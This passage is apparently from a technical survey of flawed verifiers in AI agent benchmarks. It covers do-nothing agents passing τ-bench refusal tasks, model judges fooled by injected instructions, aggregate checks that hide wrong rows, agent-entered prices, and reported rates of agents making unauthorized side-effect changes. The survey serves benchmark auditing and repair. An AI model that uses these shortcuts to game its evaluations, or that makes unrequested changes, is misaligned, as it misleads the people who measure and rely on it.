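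Agents now answer in JSON, a common text format for labeled data. According to ServiceNow's online documentation, *WebArena-Verified*, the answer has fields for the type of task (retrieving information, changing something or navigating to a page), the status, the retrieved data and any error details. In the documentation's example, the retrieved data is a list of five months with a count for each. If the verifier compares the whole list with the reference, an agent that adds more months or gives several counts for the same month will fail. ServiceNow defends the format on the grounds that modern models rarely have trouble writing valid JSON.

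The status field also stops empty replies from passing, because an agent that finds nothing has to report a specific code, such as `NOT_FOUND_ERROR`. But there are only a few codes, so they are easy to guess. An agent that returned `NOT_FOUND_ERROR` on every task without opening the website would pass every task where that is the expected result. Reporting the score on unanswerable questions separately would expose such an agent, because it would get all of those right and fail everything else.

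### Network events instead of answers

Some WebArena tasks ask the agent to change something, such as publishing a post, so checking the agent's final answer is not enough. *WebArena Verified* describes checking the state of the website's backend, which stores the data. The software's PyPI download page, *A verified version of the WebArena Benchmark*, describes verifiers that read the agent's responses and a recording of network traffic.

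To confirm a new forum post, the verifier may look for a particular request from the browser and a reply with code 302, which redirects the browser to another page. This is much harder to fake than a sentence in the final answer. But if the verifier checks only that exchange and not the stored data, an agent that publishes the post and then deletes it would also pass.

The check can also fail valid work, as *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) points out. The paper presents Baya, an agent that writes a program for each task and runs it against the website's API, an interface for software. Baya can create the requested post without sending the request that the browser would have sent, so the check fails even though the post exists. The check therefore requires a particular method, although the instruction specified only a result.

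Baya's developers replaced the network check with checks of the answer and the resulting website. A third group of tasks originally tested whether the browser had ended on the right page, which doesn't suit an agent that doesn't need a browser. For these tasks, the developers required the agent to return content that appears only on the right page. This is a reasonable substitute, but it brings back string matching. If the check searches for that content anywhere in the reply, an agent can again pass by copying all the pages it finds.

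For the browser agents they compared with Baya, the developers also accepted a pass from the original network check. Accepting a pass from either check reduces false rejections, but any wrong outcome that either check accepts then counts as a success.

Better checks can't fix every task. Baya's developers used the revised instructions and still excluded 42 of the 623 single-website tasks. They considered these tasks too ambiguous or underspecified, or found that even a fully capable browser agent could not complete them reliably.

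### Model judges and majority votes

A model judge can accept a paraphrase without hand-written rules, but its verdicts may be unreliable. The judge also reads the agent's reply, which Wang and colleagues warn can contain instructions to the judge. An agent that passes by including such instructions comes close to tampering with the check.

One way to make a judge more reliable is to ask it several times. *Surfer 2* (2025), a report on an agent that operates computers, used a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges to assess final answers on WebArena. Suppose that a single judge accepts a certain wrong answer with probability p, and that the five verdicts are independent. At least three of the five then accept it with probability

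10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

If each judge has a 10% chance of accepting the wrong answer, the vote accepts it less than 1% of the time. If each has a 70% chance, the vote accepts it 84% of the time, which is worse than using one judge. Voting removes occasional mistakes but reinforces the ones a judge usually makes, so five copies of a judge that reliably accepts empty replies will accept them too.

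Zhang and colleagues' tests of MCP-Atlas show both kinds of mistake. MCP-Atlas measures how well agents use external tools, and a single model judge scores the answers to all 500 tasks against lists of factual claims. They gave this judge answers whose correct verdicts they knew. The judge's prompt allows numbers to differ from the reference by up to 5%, so they also tried values just inside and just outside that limit.

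| Answer given to the judge | Correct verdict | Tasks with the wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The reference claims, word for word | Pass | 25 |
| A correct paraphrase | Pass | 47 |
| Numbers 4% off | Pass | 100 |
| Numbers 6% off | Fail | 40 |

They also scored the same input twice with the judge's temperature set to zero, which is supposed to make a model's output repeatable. The verdict changed on 72 of the 500 tasks.

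The number of unstable tasks is probably much higher than 72, because even if a judge decided by tossing a coin, two verdicts on the same task would differ only half the time. If the two scorings were independent, 72 changes suggest that at least about 144 tasks, more than a quarter of the benchmark, have no fixed verdict. Many of these changes cancel out across the benchmark, so the average score may be fairly stable even though the verdict on a single attempt can be a matter of luck.

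This instability probably also explains some of the 47 rejected paraphrases, since the judge failed 25 tasks even when it received the reference claims word for word. A vote would help with such errors if the judge is right most of the time. It would help little on a task where the judge is right about half the time, and not at all on a paraphrase that the judge consistently misreads. The errors near the 5% limit don't need a vote, because a program can calculate the difference if the agent submits the number in a separate field.

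## State and data checks that accept unchanged, incomplete or corrupted results

Customer-service agents do most of their work in a database, such as booking flights, changing addresses and cancelling orders, so a verifier can inspect the stored records without interpreting anything the agent wrote. This avoids many of the problems with free-text answers, but it works badly when the correct outcome is no change, or when the verifier tests only a summary of the data.

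### Comparing a database with a goal state

The verifier needs a goal state to compare with the final state. A developer can produce one by running the reference solution on a fresh copy of the initial state and saving the result. The *τ-Bench* paper describes comparing the database at the end of a conversation with an annotated goal state.

Suppose a check passes an attempt if the final state matches the goal state and fails it otherwise. An agent that does nothing leaves the initial state unchanged, so it passes exactly when the goal state is the same as the initial state, that is, when the reference solution makes no lasting change. If the task is to move a passenger from a Monday flight to a Tuesday flight, the goal state differs from the initial state in one reservation. An agent that does nothing then fails, and so does one that books a Wednesday flight.

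A state check gives wrong verdicts when its goal state is wrong. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the 50 airline tasks and drops the others because of faults in the grading or the task description. In some of the dropped tasks, the answer key includes cancellations that the airline's policy forbids, so an agent that follows the policy fails.

Comparing with a single goal state also assumes that there is only one correct result. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) gives a purchasing example where this is false. Two customers each order ten units of a product, the warehouse has five, and two suppliers offer the rest at the same price and delivery time. The agent can use either supplier and give the stock to either customer, so a check against one stored goal state would reject most of the correct results. The paper's verifier instead checks that the final state obeys the task's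 rules and costs no more than the cheapest plan, which an optimization program finds in advance.

### Refusals on τ-bench

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel and refund a ticket that is non-refundable. The agent should look up the reservation, notice this and refuse. The correct final state of the database is therefore the same as its initial state (g = s₀), so an agent that stops without reading the request also passes.

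An agent can pass 19 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench (38%) by doing nothing, because their checks accept an unchanged state. Zhu's slides *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* compare this with the 35% that o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model from early 2025, scored on the same tasks.

The do-nothing agent compares even better with real agents on pass^k, the reliability measure that τ-bench introduced, which is the share of tasks that an agent passes in all of k attempts. Suppose a real agent has a 60% chance of passing each task on each independent attempt. Its chance of passing a task four times in a row is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. The do-nothing agent passes the same 19 tasks every time, so its pass^k is 38% for any k, as Zhu and colleagues note. At k = 4, it would look almost three times as reliable as the real agent.

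Passing the no-op is a false positive because a customer who asks for a refund and hears nothing back hasn't been helped, even though the airline correctly kept the money.

Zhu and colleagues classify the flaw inconsistently. Their paper uses it as an example of poor task validity, but their project website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, scores τ-bench 100 for task validity and 50 for outcome validity. The website's classification makes more sense, because handling the request properly requires knowledge of the ticket rules, but the verifier never checks for evidence of that knowledge.

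In 2025 the auditors announced a patch meant to stop a do-nothing agent from scoring 38%, but the problem persisted in τ²-bench. In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported an audit of 146 of its airline and banking tasks. On 24 of them, all from the airline domain, the reference solution makes no call that changes the database, so a do-nothing agent passes the database comparison. One of the 24 also requires certain information in the agent's messages. The other 23 have no further check, so the do-nothing agent gets full marks.

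### Evidence that could separate a refusal from inaction

An agent that refuses a request after checking the facts leaves the database in the same state as an agent that does nothing, so a verifier needs other evidence to distinguish them. The simplest evidence is the agent's reply. Requiring the word "non-refundable" in the reply fails the agent that does nothing, but an agent that gives this reply to every request will pass without looking anything up.

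The trajectory is better evidence because it shows whether the agent opened the reservation. τ²-bench can check for expected tool calls, but the 24 tasks don't use this option. An agent can't fake such a call by claiming to have made it, since the benchmark's own software runs the tool. It could still open the reservation, ignore the contents and refuse. A fixed list of expected calls may also reject an agent that found the same information with another tool. Zhu and colleagues' website recommends measuring the process alongside the outcome, which would at least reveal these cases.

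A developer could also give the agent a tool that records a refusal, including the reservation and the reason. The goal state would then differ from the initial state, so an agent that does nothing would fail. An agent might still guess the reason if there are only a few to choose from.

In one τ²-bench banking task, a customer asks whether she qualifies for a rebate on her card's annual fee, and the agent has to verify her identity and log that it did so. Zhang and colleagues took a successful run and deleted only the logging call and its result. The customer still gave her date of birth and address in the conversation, but the database no longer contained a record of the verification, so the official verifier correctly failed the run. A verifier written by a language model passed it because it accepted the date of birth in the conversation as proof.

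Pairing tasks would work without any new tools. The agent would get the same request twice, once for a refundable ticket and once for a non-refundable one, and pass only if it refunded the first and left the second unchanged. An agent that does nothing would fail, as would one that grants every refund. An agent that guesses at random would pass a quarter of the time. Pairing doesn't test whether the agent told the second customer anything, so the verifier should still check the reply.

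### Near-misses on τ²-bench

On another 33 τ²-bench tasks, the verifier rejects the no-op but accepts at least one near-miss. Zhang and colleagues created the near-misses by removing one step from the reference solution or changing one argument to a neighboring value. The verifier rejected an average of 53% of them on these tasks and all of them on the remaining 89. It never rejected a harmless variation, such as an extra lookup, so all the errors they found were false acceptances.

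They conclude that, on the 33 tasks, an agent that skips one required step or gets one argument off by one passes about half the time. That rate applies to the mistakes they constructed, and the verifier might catch real agents' mistakes more or less often. The rate is also much lower across the benchmark's 122 tasks that reject the no-op, where the verifier misses an average of 33 × 47% / 122, or about 13%, of near-misses.

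Comparing the complete final database with the goal state can miss a skipped step if that step only reads data. Suppose an agent should look up a customer's membership level to find out how many free bags she gets. If it guesses the right number instead, the final database still matches the goal state. The customer gets the correct booking, so the attempt is wrong only if the benchmark is supposed to measure the procedure as well as the result. But an agent that guesses will eventually book the wrong number of bags for another customer.

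Near-misses save an agent little work, but they matter when comparing strong agents, which are more likely to miss a task by one step than to do nothing.

### Totals that hide wrong rows

A data task can produce thousands of rows, and its author may check only a few totals. *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark with difficult tasks from fields such as data processing, biology and finance, has a separate verifier for each task. Zhang and colleagues audited 82 of these verifiers. One grades a task in which the agent must process transaction records and assign each transaction to a customer. It compares five aggregate counts with the expected values but never checks which customer each transaction was assigned to. An output that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer" gets full marks.

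Totals can hide many errors. In an invented example, Ada and Ben each made two transactions, and two agents get all four customer assignments wrong. One labels every customer as unknown, and the other swaps Ada and Ben.

| Transaction | Amount | Correct customer | All unknown | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Ada | Unknown | Ben |
| 2 | 50 | Ada | Unknown | Ben |
| 3 | 70 | Ben | Unknown | Ada |
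| 4 | 80 | Ben | Unknown | Ada |

A verifier could calculate the following totals from each output:

| Total | Correct output | All unknown | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of transactions | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of all amounts | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Ada's transactions | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Ada's amount | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Ben's amount | 150 | 0 | 150 |

If the verifier tests only the number of transactions and the overall sum, both wrong outputs pass. Also testing each customer's total catches the output with unknown customers, but the swapped output still passes all five tests, even though every row is wrong.

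There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign four transactions to two customers. All 16 have the right overall count and sum, and two of them also have the right totals for each customer. If the verifier compares each transaction's customer with the expected one, only the correct assignment passes.

Labeling everyone as unknown is the more serious of the two wrong outputs because it skips matching transactions to customers, which is probably the hard part of the task. The swapped output takes about as much work as the correct one, so an agent looking for an easy pass has no reason to produce it. It is the kind of result that comes from a programming error.

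### Unexecuted scripts and free false findings

Another *Agents' Last Exam* task involves survival analysis, which uses statistical methods to estimate the time until an event such as a death or a machine failure. The verifier searches the agent's script for five text patterns but never runs it. Zhang and colleagues found that a single line of dead code satisfies the patterns. The verifier also passed a solution whose survival times were random numbers. A text search over a configuration file has the same weakness, but this script is supposed to produce scientific results.

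A third verifier grades a list of genes that are more or less active in one group of samples than in another. Let P be the set of genes the agent reports and T the set that really differ. Precision is the share of reported genes that are right:

precision = |P ∩ T| / |P|.

The verifier calculates precision only over the genes that really differ. This removes false findings from the denominator, so any list with at least one correct gene gets a precision of 100%. Suppose 200 of 20,000 genes really differ. An agent that reports all 20,000 has a precision of 1%, but the verifier would calculate 100%. Checking recall, the share of the 200 genes that the agent found, wouldn't help, because reporting every gene also gives a recall of 100%.

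Other verifiers check only part of the required result. An option-pricing task also requires the exercise boundary, the prices at which the holder should exercise the option early, but the verifier never compares the submitted boundary with the expected one. Another verifier makes the opposite error and gives a score of zero for standard syntax in SLURM, a program that schedules jobs on computer clusters.

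Zhang and colleagues confirmed defects in 27 of the 82 verifiers by running a counterexample. The count rises to 62 with the addition of suspected defects that a second model tried and failed to refute, but that nobody confirmed by running them. Both counts include verifiers that are too strict as well as ones that are too lenient, so 27 is not the number of verifiers with a shortcut. Of the 158 individual defects that the second model failed to refute, 91 make a verifier too lenient, 19 omit a required check and 29 make it too strict, so most of the defective verifiers are probably too weak.

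### Corrupted outputs on two terminal benchmarks

Some verifiers are much better at rejecting incomplete or corrupted results. Zhang and colleagues also tested Terminal-Bench 4.0, the August 2026 version of the benchmark, and TB-Science, a related set of scientific research tasks. In some cases, they damaged one of the files that the reference solution leaves, for instance by multiplying a number by 1.1, removing a record, cutting off the last 10% or emptying the file. In others, they ran the reference solution without its last quarter or its last effective line.

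| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | TB-Science |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks tested | 33 | 39 |
| Altered solutions | 133 | 146 |
| Rejected | 89 | 100 |
| Accepted and harmless | 34 | 41 |
| Accepted but wrong | 10 | 5 |

These verifiers accepted nearly a third of the altered outputs. Most of the accepted alterations were harmless, so the verifiers were right to accept them. Many of the shortened scripts had lost only a line that prints a message or checks that a file exists. In one TB-Science task, the researchers changed a comparison in the solution's code from "at most zero" to "below zero", and the solution still worked.

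The checks wrongly accepted ten altered solutions on Terminal-Bench and five on TB-Science that violate a task requirement. If all the rejected solutions were wrong, the false-positive rates are 10% (10/99) and 5% (5/105). A no-op failed on all 72 tasks.

Verifiers accepted a wrong output in six Terminal-Bench tasks and three TB-Science tasks. Zhang and colleagues' summary lists these counts next to totals of 66 and 70 tasks, which makes the problem look smaller than it is. They excluded many of those tasks before testing any corruption, mostly because the reference solution didn't reach full marks in their environment. Among the tasks they tested, the verifier accepted a wrong output in 18% on Terminal-Bench and 8% on TB-Science. These rates could still be too low, because the researchers applied the same generic alterations to every task and did not look for gaps in each verifier.

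In one TB-Science task, the agent has to write a program that locates damage in a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. The initial state already contains a placeholder program that returns the center of the plate for any input. A check that the program runs and returns a point on the plate would pass this placeholder even if the agent had changed nothing, and three of the verifiers that language models wrote for the task did pass it. The official verifier runs the program on seven hidden recordings of damaged plates and requires an error of at most 2 cm on each. It also includes a test that the placeholder has to fail.

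Another model-written verifier worked without hidden recordings. It added artificial damage to the healthy plate's signals at three points, each 5.7 cm from the center, and required an error of at most 3 cm. The placeholder failed and the reference solution passed. Because the verifier placed the damage, it had the right answers without taking them from any file the agent could read.

### Values that the agent wrote

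A verifier that checks the right quantity can still be wrong if it relies on the agent to report that quantity. Rana and Ivanov's ERP-Bench contains 300 tasks in Odoo, an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system that companies use to manage purchases, stock and production. A typical task is to fulfill customer orders at the lowest cost while meeting deadlines and following supplier rules. ERP-Bench calculates the total cost from the final state of the ERP system and compares it with the lowest possible cost. If it took the total from the agent's closing message, the agent could report a false one.

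The final state can also contain unreliable values, because the agent wrote part of it. For example, buyers can often edit the unit price on a purchase order. Suppose the cheapest plan costs $10,000 and the agent orders the same goods from a supplier that charges $12,000. If the verifier adds up the prices on the orders, the agent can make its plan look optimal by entering lower prices.

To prevent this, the verifier should take only the agent's decisions from the order and look up everything else. For each order line i, it reads the quantity qᵢ and the supplier, finds that supplier's price pᵢ in a copy of the price list from before the agent started, and calculates

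cost = Σ qᵢpᵢ.

An edited price then has no effect. The same reasoning applies to delivery dates, which the verifier can calculate from the supplier's delivery time.

Rana and Ivanov use another safeguard that would catch some invented prices. They flag any attempt that satisfies all the rules at a cost below the proven minimum. No real plan can do this, so either the task's specification contains a mistake or the agent has found a hole in the verifier. The flag would catch an agent that sets every price to zero, but not one that knows the minimum and lowers the cost to exactly 10,000 dollars.

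Calculating the cost also matters for agents that don't cheat. In tests with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and three open-weight models, the agents satisfied all the rules in 25.9% of attempts but found an optimal plan in only 17.4%. About a third of the attempts that satisfied the rules therefore cost more than necessary or fell short in some other part of the objective, and a verifier that checked only the rules would have passed them.

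Checking only whether an agent followed the rules can also reward inaction, because an agent that orders nothing can't choose a forbidden supplier or exceed the available stock. ERP-Bench gives partial credit for satisfied rules, so a no-op could otherwise earn points, but certain basic failures reduce the score to zero. A no-op scored zero on all 300 tasks, and the reference solution got full marks on all of them. ERP-Bench's checks could still accept near-misses, as the 33 τ²-bench tasks do even though they also reject the no-op and accept the reference solution.

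### Broken page selectors on OSWorld

Checks on a website's state can also reject correct work because the website has changed. Some OSWorld tasks use live websites, and their verifiers find page elements with selectors, rules that identify an element by its label or position in the page's code. In an example from ddkang's post *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, the verifier looked for an element with the label "search-date". The website's owners had removed that label, so the verifier found nothing and failed an agent that had completed the task correctly.

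Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks. They report that this lowered the measured success rate of UI-TARS, an open-source agent, by 28 percentage points. But 13 of 46 is also 28%, so the loss could be this large only if the agent would otherwise have completed all 13 broken tasks. The figure is probably an upper limit.

A broken selector can also produce a false positive. If the task is to delete an item and the verifier checks that the item no longer appears, a selector that finds nothing will make the verifier report success even if the item is still there. On their website, Zhu and colleagues recommend using frozen copies of websites, which prevent both errors. With a live site, the verifier could confirm that the selector finds the item before the agent starts.

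Outdated environments also affect tasks outside the web. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re list them among the faults that build up in agent benchmarks, along with overspecified instructions and underspecified verifiers. Their repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points, but the agents' ranking barely changed. The old scores had therefore understated some agents' abilities, though they still ranked the agents fairly accurately.

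## State checks that ignore side effects

A verifier can pass an agent that made every requested change but also did damage elsewhere. This happens when the verifier checks the postcondition (the requested changes were made) but not the frame condition (everything else stayed the same). In the invoice task, a verifier might check only that the seven overdue invoices are in the archive. An agent that moved all 40 invoices there would pass.

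Moving everything is also easier than finding the right seven, so here the missing frame condition gives the agent a shortcut. WorkArena, a set of browser tasks in the business software ServiceNow, may have a similar gap. Abrich cites a GitHub report, based on reading the source code, that the verifier for WorkArena's deletion tasks would accept an agent that also deletes unrelated records.

Most side effects, however, don't save the agent any work. An agent that sends a payment request twice has done the whole task, but the pass is still a false positive because someone has been asked for the same money twice.

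### Planting errors in correct runs

Abrich audited 39 tasks from WorkArena and 48 from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated everyday apps such as Venmo and Spotify through their APIs. The WorkArena tasks were built from 13 templates and the AppWorld tasks from 16. Tasks from the same template differ only in details such as names and amounts.

The method adapts mutation testing, in which programmers plant faults in a program to find out whether its tests notice them. Abrich planted the faults in correct runs:

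1. Take the benchmark's reference solution and make one edit, such as leaving out a step, changing a value or adding something that nobody requested.
2. Execute the edited solution from a fresh initial state, using only the benchmark's normal actions.
3. Read the resulting data with a separate end-state check.
4. Run the benchmark's own verifier, unmodified.

A pass counts as a confirmed false positive only if the end-state check shows that the planted error took effect. Without this check, the audit's count would have been too high, because repeating an action often changes nothing, as when someone likes a song they have already liked.

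### A payment request sent twice

One AppWorld task asks the agent to request money from each coworker who hasn't paid for a work dinner. The reference solution sends three requests. Abrich's edited version sends the last request twice, so one coworker gets two identical requests and an extra notification.

AppWorld's tests for this task catch some side effects but miss duplicate payment requests. They check which database tables changed, and they fail an agent that edits or deletes an existing request. To check the new requests, they build a dictionary of the amount requested from each person and compare it with the expected shares. The dictionary holds only one entry per person. If the agent asks Ana for 30 dollars, Ben for 25 and Cleo for 40, and then asks Cleo for 40 again, the four requests become the three entries the tests expect.

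In a Python dictionary, a later value also replaces an earlier one for the same key, so an agent that mistakenly asks Cleo for 400 dollars and then asks for 40 might pass too, although Abrich didn't test this.

A second template, in which the agent adds songs to a queue, has the same problem. Its tests compare sets of songs, which ignore duplicates, so an agent can add a song twice without failing. Adding a duplicate passed the tests in all three tasks of both templates.

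The verifiers accepted a repeated last step in 39 of the 48 tasks. In 33 of these, the repeat wrote nothing more to the database, so Abrich leaves them unconfirmed. In the other 15 tasks, which came from five templates, the repeat did add writes. The verifiers accepted six of these repeats and rejected nine, including a duplicate text message, a duplicate Venmo payment and a folder compressed twice. Whether AppWorld rejects a duplicate therefore depends on how each template's author wrote the comparison.

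The repair added one assertion to each template. The payment task now requires exactly one new request for each coworker who owes money, and the song task requires the queue to grow by exactly the number of requested songs. AppWorld's guide for task authors recommends this kind of count. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs, as well as all 13 archived agent runs that the original tests had passed.

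Agents make this mistake even when nobody plants it. In AppWorld's released runs from 2024, agents created a payment request in 249 runs. In 29 of these, the agent repeated the call with identical contents, and at least six of the 29 left two identical requests in the database. All 29 runs failed, nine of them partly because a test required exactly one new request. These runs used other templates, so they don't show how often agents create duplicates in the two faulty ones.

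Retries are one likely cause of side effects. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) cites a study by J. Li in which frontier agents repeated a write in 56–74% of episodes where its outcome was still pending or the request had arrived twice.

### A form field that the task never mentioned

In WorkArena's form tasks, an agent has to create a record, such as a technical incident report. The verifier checks the saved values of the fields that the task names. For all other fields, it relies on a script in the web page that sets a flag when one of them changes, and the agent gets no reward if the flag is set. But the flag exists only in that page, and submitting the form loads a new page, so the flag has usually disappeared by the time the verifier checks for it.

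Abrich compared pairs of runs in which one run filled in only the requested fields and the other also filled in an extra field, such as the contact type. A separate query confirmed that the extra value was in the saved record. The verifier passed both runs in all 36 complete pairs.

These pairs cover 12 fields on two of the four forms, with three random seeds per field. Of the 84 pairs Abrich had scheduled, 27 were unusable because WorkArena assigned new serial numbers that broke the comparison, and 21 because the extra field was hidden, read-only or disabled.

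In this experiment, the verifier ran once, after submission. BrowserGym, the framework that runs WorkArena, calls the verifier after every step, and a step can contain several actions. If the agent submits the form in a separate step, the verifier has a chance to read the flag first. Abrich tested this with the same 12 fields, filling in the extra one either before or after the requested ones. (A reference field stores a link to another record.)

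| Extra field | When the run filled it in | Runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any type | First | 12 | Rejected before submission |
| Drop-down | Last | 4 | Rejected before submission |
| Text or reference | Last | 8 | Full reward |
| None | – | 12 | Full reward |

Abrich attributes the difference to timing. A drop-down registers a change as soon as someone chooses an option, but a text field does so only when the cursor leaves it. If the agent fills in a text field last, the cursor leaves it only when the agent clicks the submit button, and the new page then erases the flag. The verdict on the same unwanted change can therefore depend on the order in which an agent fills in the form.

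Abrich repaired the verifier by storing the flag in the browser outside the page. The repaired copy rejected all 12 runs with an extra field and accepted all 12 correct ones. Abrich also mentions, but didn't test, comparing the other fields of the saved record with their default values. This might be more robust because it wouldn't depend on the page at all.

### Omissions and wrong values as controls

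The same verifiers did much better when the planted error was missing or incorrect work.

| Planted error | Benchmark | Runs | Rejected | Confirmed false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | AppWorld | 168 | 168 | 0 |
| Missing or wrong work | WorkArena | 93 | 84 | 0 |
| Unrequested change | AppWorld | 48 | 9 | 6 |
| Unrequested change | WorkArena | 36 | 0 | 36 |

The nine WorkArena runs that passed despite an omission were correct, because the omitted field already defaulted to the requested value. Abrich also gave each verifier the correct run of a nearly identical task that differed in one detail, such as the amount or recipient. The verifiers rejected all 118 of these runs.

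The striking contrast partly reflects where Abrich looked, since Abrich made every edit after reading the verifier's source code. Tasks from the same template almost always got the same verdict, so the six AppWorld duplicates amount to two independent findings. The only unrequested change Abrich tried in AppWorld was repeating the last step, so the results don't show how AppWorld's tests treat a deleted contact or a message to the wrong person.

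An earlier version of the audit wrongly counted nine more WorkArena false positives, until Abrich discovered that the test program had overwritten the serial numbers the verifier expected.

In the August 2026 preprint *Mutation testing of task-scoped state oracles in software-agent benchmarks*, as Abrich describes it, Sun altered stored final states instead of actions, then reran the official verifiers of τ²-bench, AppWorld and ToolSandbox. ToolSandbox is a benchmark of conversations in which agents use tools that change stored data. The verifiers rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations, and the ten they missed were all collateral changes in ToolSandbox.

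Sun's and Abrich's studies agree that the errors they found concern the frame condition. They don't conflict over AppWorld, because Sun's AppWorld sample contained no collateral change that could be applied. Altering a stored state takes less work than executing a whole run, but it can't reveal a fault like WorkArena's, which depends on when the agent acts and when the verifier checks the state.

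### How often agents exceed the request

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) directly measures unrequested changes, which it calls "collateral damage". It tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a built-in trap. In one task, the user wants a reply to a customer's email about an outage that also has an internal ticket. Some agents reply and also comment on the ticket.

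Among the runs that achieved their goal, 12.8% also made a change the user hadn't authorized. The reported rates imply that about 190 of these roughly 250 runs were on 45 ambiguous tasks, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when there are two. The agent is supposed to ask which one the user means, so any change counts as unauthorized. These tasks have no goal condition, so every run on them counts as achieving its goal.

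On the 156 clear tasks, 4.1% of the runs that achieved the goal also made an unauthorized change. This is the better estimate of how often a verifier that checks only the goal would pass a run with an unauthorized change. The tasks were designed to tempt agents, so the rate could be lower in ordinary office work.

Ignoring side effects can also hide differences between models. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 achieved the goal at nearly the same rate, in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorized changes in 23.9% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

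Extra changes are common in failed attempts too. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 customer-service and employee-support tasks. In an analysis of 79,853 failed attempts, 77.6% contained wrong values, 43.3% contained an unintended extra change, and 25.4% lacked a required one. Many of the attempts with extra changes also contained other errors, so a verifier that ignored extra changes wouldn't have passed all of them.

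### Four ways to detect unrequested changes

The smallest fix is a count assertion like Abrich's, which takes one line and rejects few correct runs. But it covers only the table its author thought to count, so an agent that sends the right three payment requests and also deletes a contact would still pass.

A much broader check compares the whole final state with a goal state. Li and colleagues do this for every Thinkingbox task and call the goal state a golden state. The agent can take any route to the result, but it fails if it leaves a duplicate row or changes an unrelated record, even if nobody anticipated that mistake.

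Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, compare the final state with the initial state instead. Agent-Diff has 224 tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Its verifier lists every record that the agent added, deleted or modified. The task author writes assertions that describe the expected changes, for instance one new calendar event with a certain title. Let Δ be the set of changes, A the assertions and F the fields that the author has chosen to ignore. An attempt passes if every assertion in A holds and

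every change in Δ is either explained by an assertion in A or affects only fields in F.

Pysklo and colleagues call the second requirement a closed-world invariant because it forbids any unlisted change. On its own, it wouldn't catch the duplicate payment request. The duplicate has the expected receiver and amount, so it matches the same assertion as the original. Agent-Diff's assertions also include an expected count, which would reject the duplicate.

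Pysklo and colleagues say that τ-bench, unlike their method, checks only the target state and not whether unrelated data changed. That criticism seems too harsh, at least for τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench, which compares complete databases and so also fails an agent that modifies an unrelated record. None of Sun's ten misses came from τ²-bench.

The fourth remedy reads the trajectory. For each task, *Task Success Is Not Enough* specifies which writes the user has authorized, down to the record and the fields. The verifier extracts all successful writes W from the trajectory and calculates

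unauthorized writes = set(W) \ (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit),

where the backslash means "without". A_explicit contains the writes that the user authorized, and A_implicit contains a few bookkeeping writes that come with them. Separately, the verifier replays the writes on the initial state and checks whether the result fulfills the goal.

Keeping the goal and the permissions separate lets the author forbid a particular write without describing every acceptable final state. But the formula has a weakness like AppWorld's. It treats W as a set, so two identical replies to the same email count as one authorized write. Counting repetitions would fix this.

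| Check | Duplicate payment request | Unrelated contact deleted | Wrong change, later undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of new requests | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Golden state | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Closed-world difference with counts | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Authorized writes | Rejects if it counts repetitions | Rejects | Rejects |

### Changes that the final state doesn't show

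The table's last column matters because some changes have consequences outside the database. Suppose a user asks an agent to move Thursday's call with a supplier from 10:00 to 11:00. The agent moves Tuesday's call by mistake, notices, moves it back and then moves Thursday's call. The calendar service emails the supplier about all three changes.

| After | Tuesday's call | Thursday's call | Emails sent so far |
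|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 10:00 | 10:00 | 0 |
| The mistake | 11:00 | 10:00 | 1 |
| The correction | 10:00 | 10:00 | 2 |
| The requested change | 10:00 | 11:00 | 3 |

A correct run ends with the same two calls at the same times, but the supplier gets one email instead of three. If the database stores outgoing email, comparing final states can reveal the extra messages. If it doesn't, the only trace may be a newer "last updated" time on Tuesday's call, a field that Agent-Diff deliberately ignores. Pysklo and colleagues also treat notifications as irrelevant to evaluation because the agent can't see them, even though the supplier can.

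A check that allows only authorized writes would reject this run because nobody authorized a change to Tuesday's call. That seems right if the supplier gets confusing messages, but harsh if the agent briefly changed a private draft and restored it, since noticing and correcting a mistake is good behavior.

Kovalenko and Redchych suggest a way to distinguish these cases. In their test environment, each tool's definition specifies whether its effect can be corrected later. Creating a task can be corrected, but sending an email can't, because the recipients have read it, even though the only change in the mailbox is a new message. Their verifier replays the trajectory and fails the agent if it took an irreversible action without first getting the user's confirmation. It also fails an agent that repeats a write such as sending or paying, or that changes data without reading it first.

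These rules follow from the tools, so nobody has to write a list of permissions for each task, but they are less precise. If the tool that moves calls counts as correctable, an agent could read Tuesday's call, move it and leave it there without breaking any rules. The check of the final state would then have to detect the change.

Comparing states also depends on the simulated tools saving what they report as saved. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, checked this for 34 tools in four benchmarks and confirmed seven defects. For example, a car-rental tool in AgentDojo repeats the requested end time in its confirmation but doesn't save it, so a booking with the wrong end time leaves the same final state as a correct one. MedAgentBench, which simulates clinical records, reports that each write succeeded but never changes a record, so a comparison of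 states would show no change whatever the agent wrote.

### Timestamps, alternative outcomes and harmless extras

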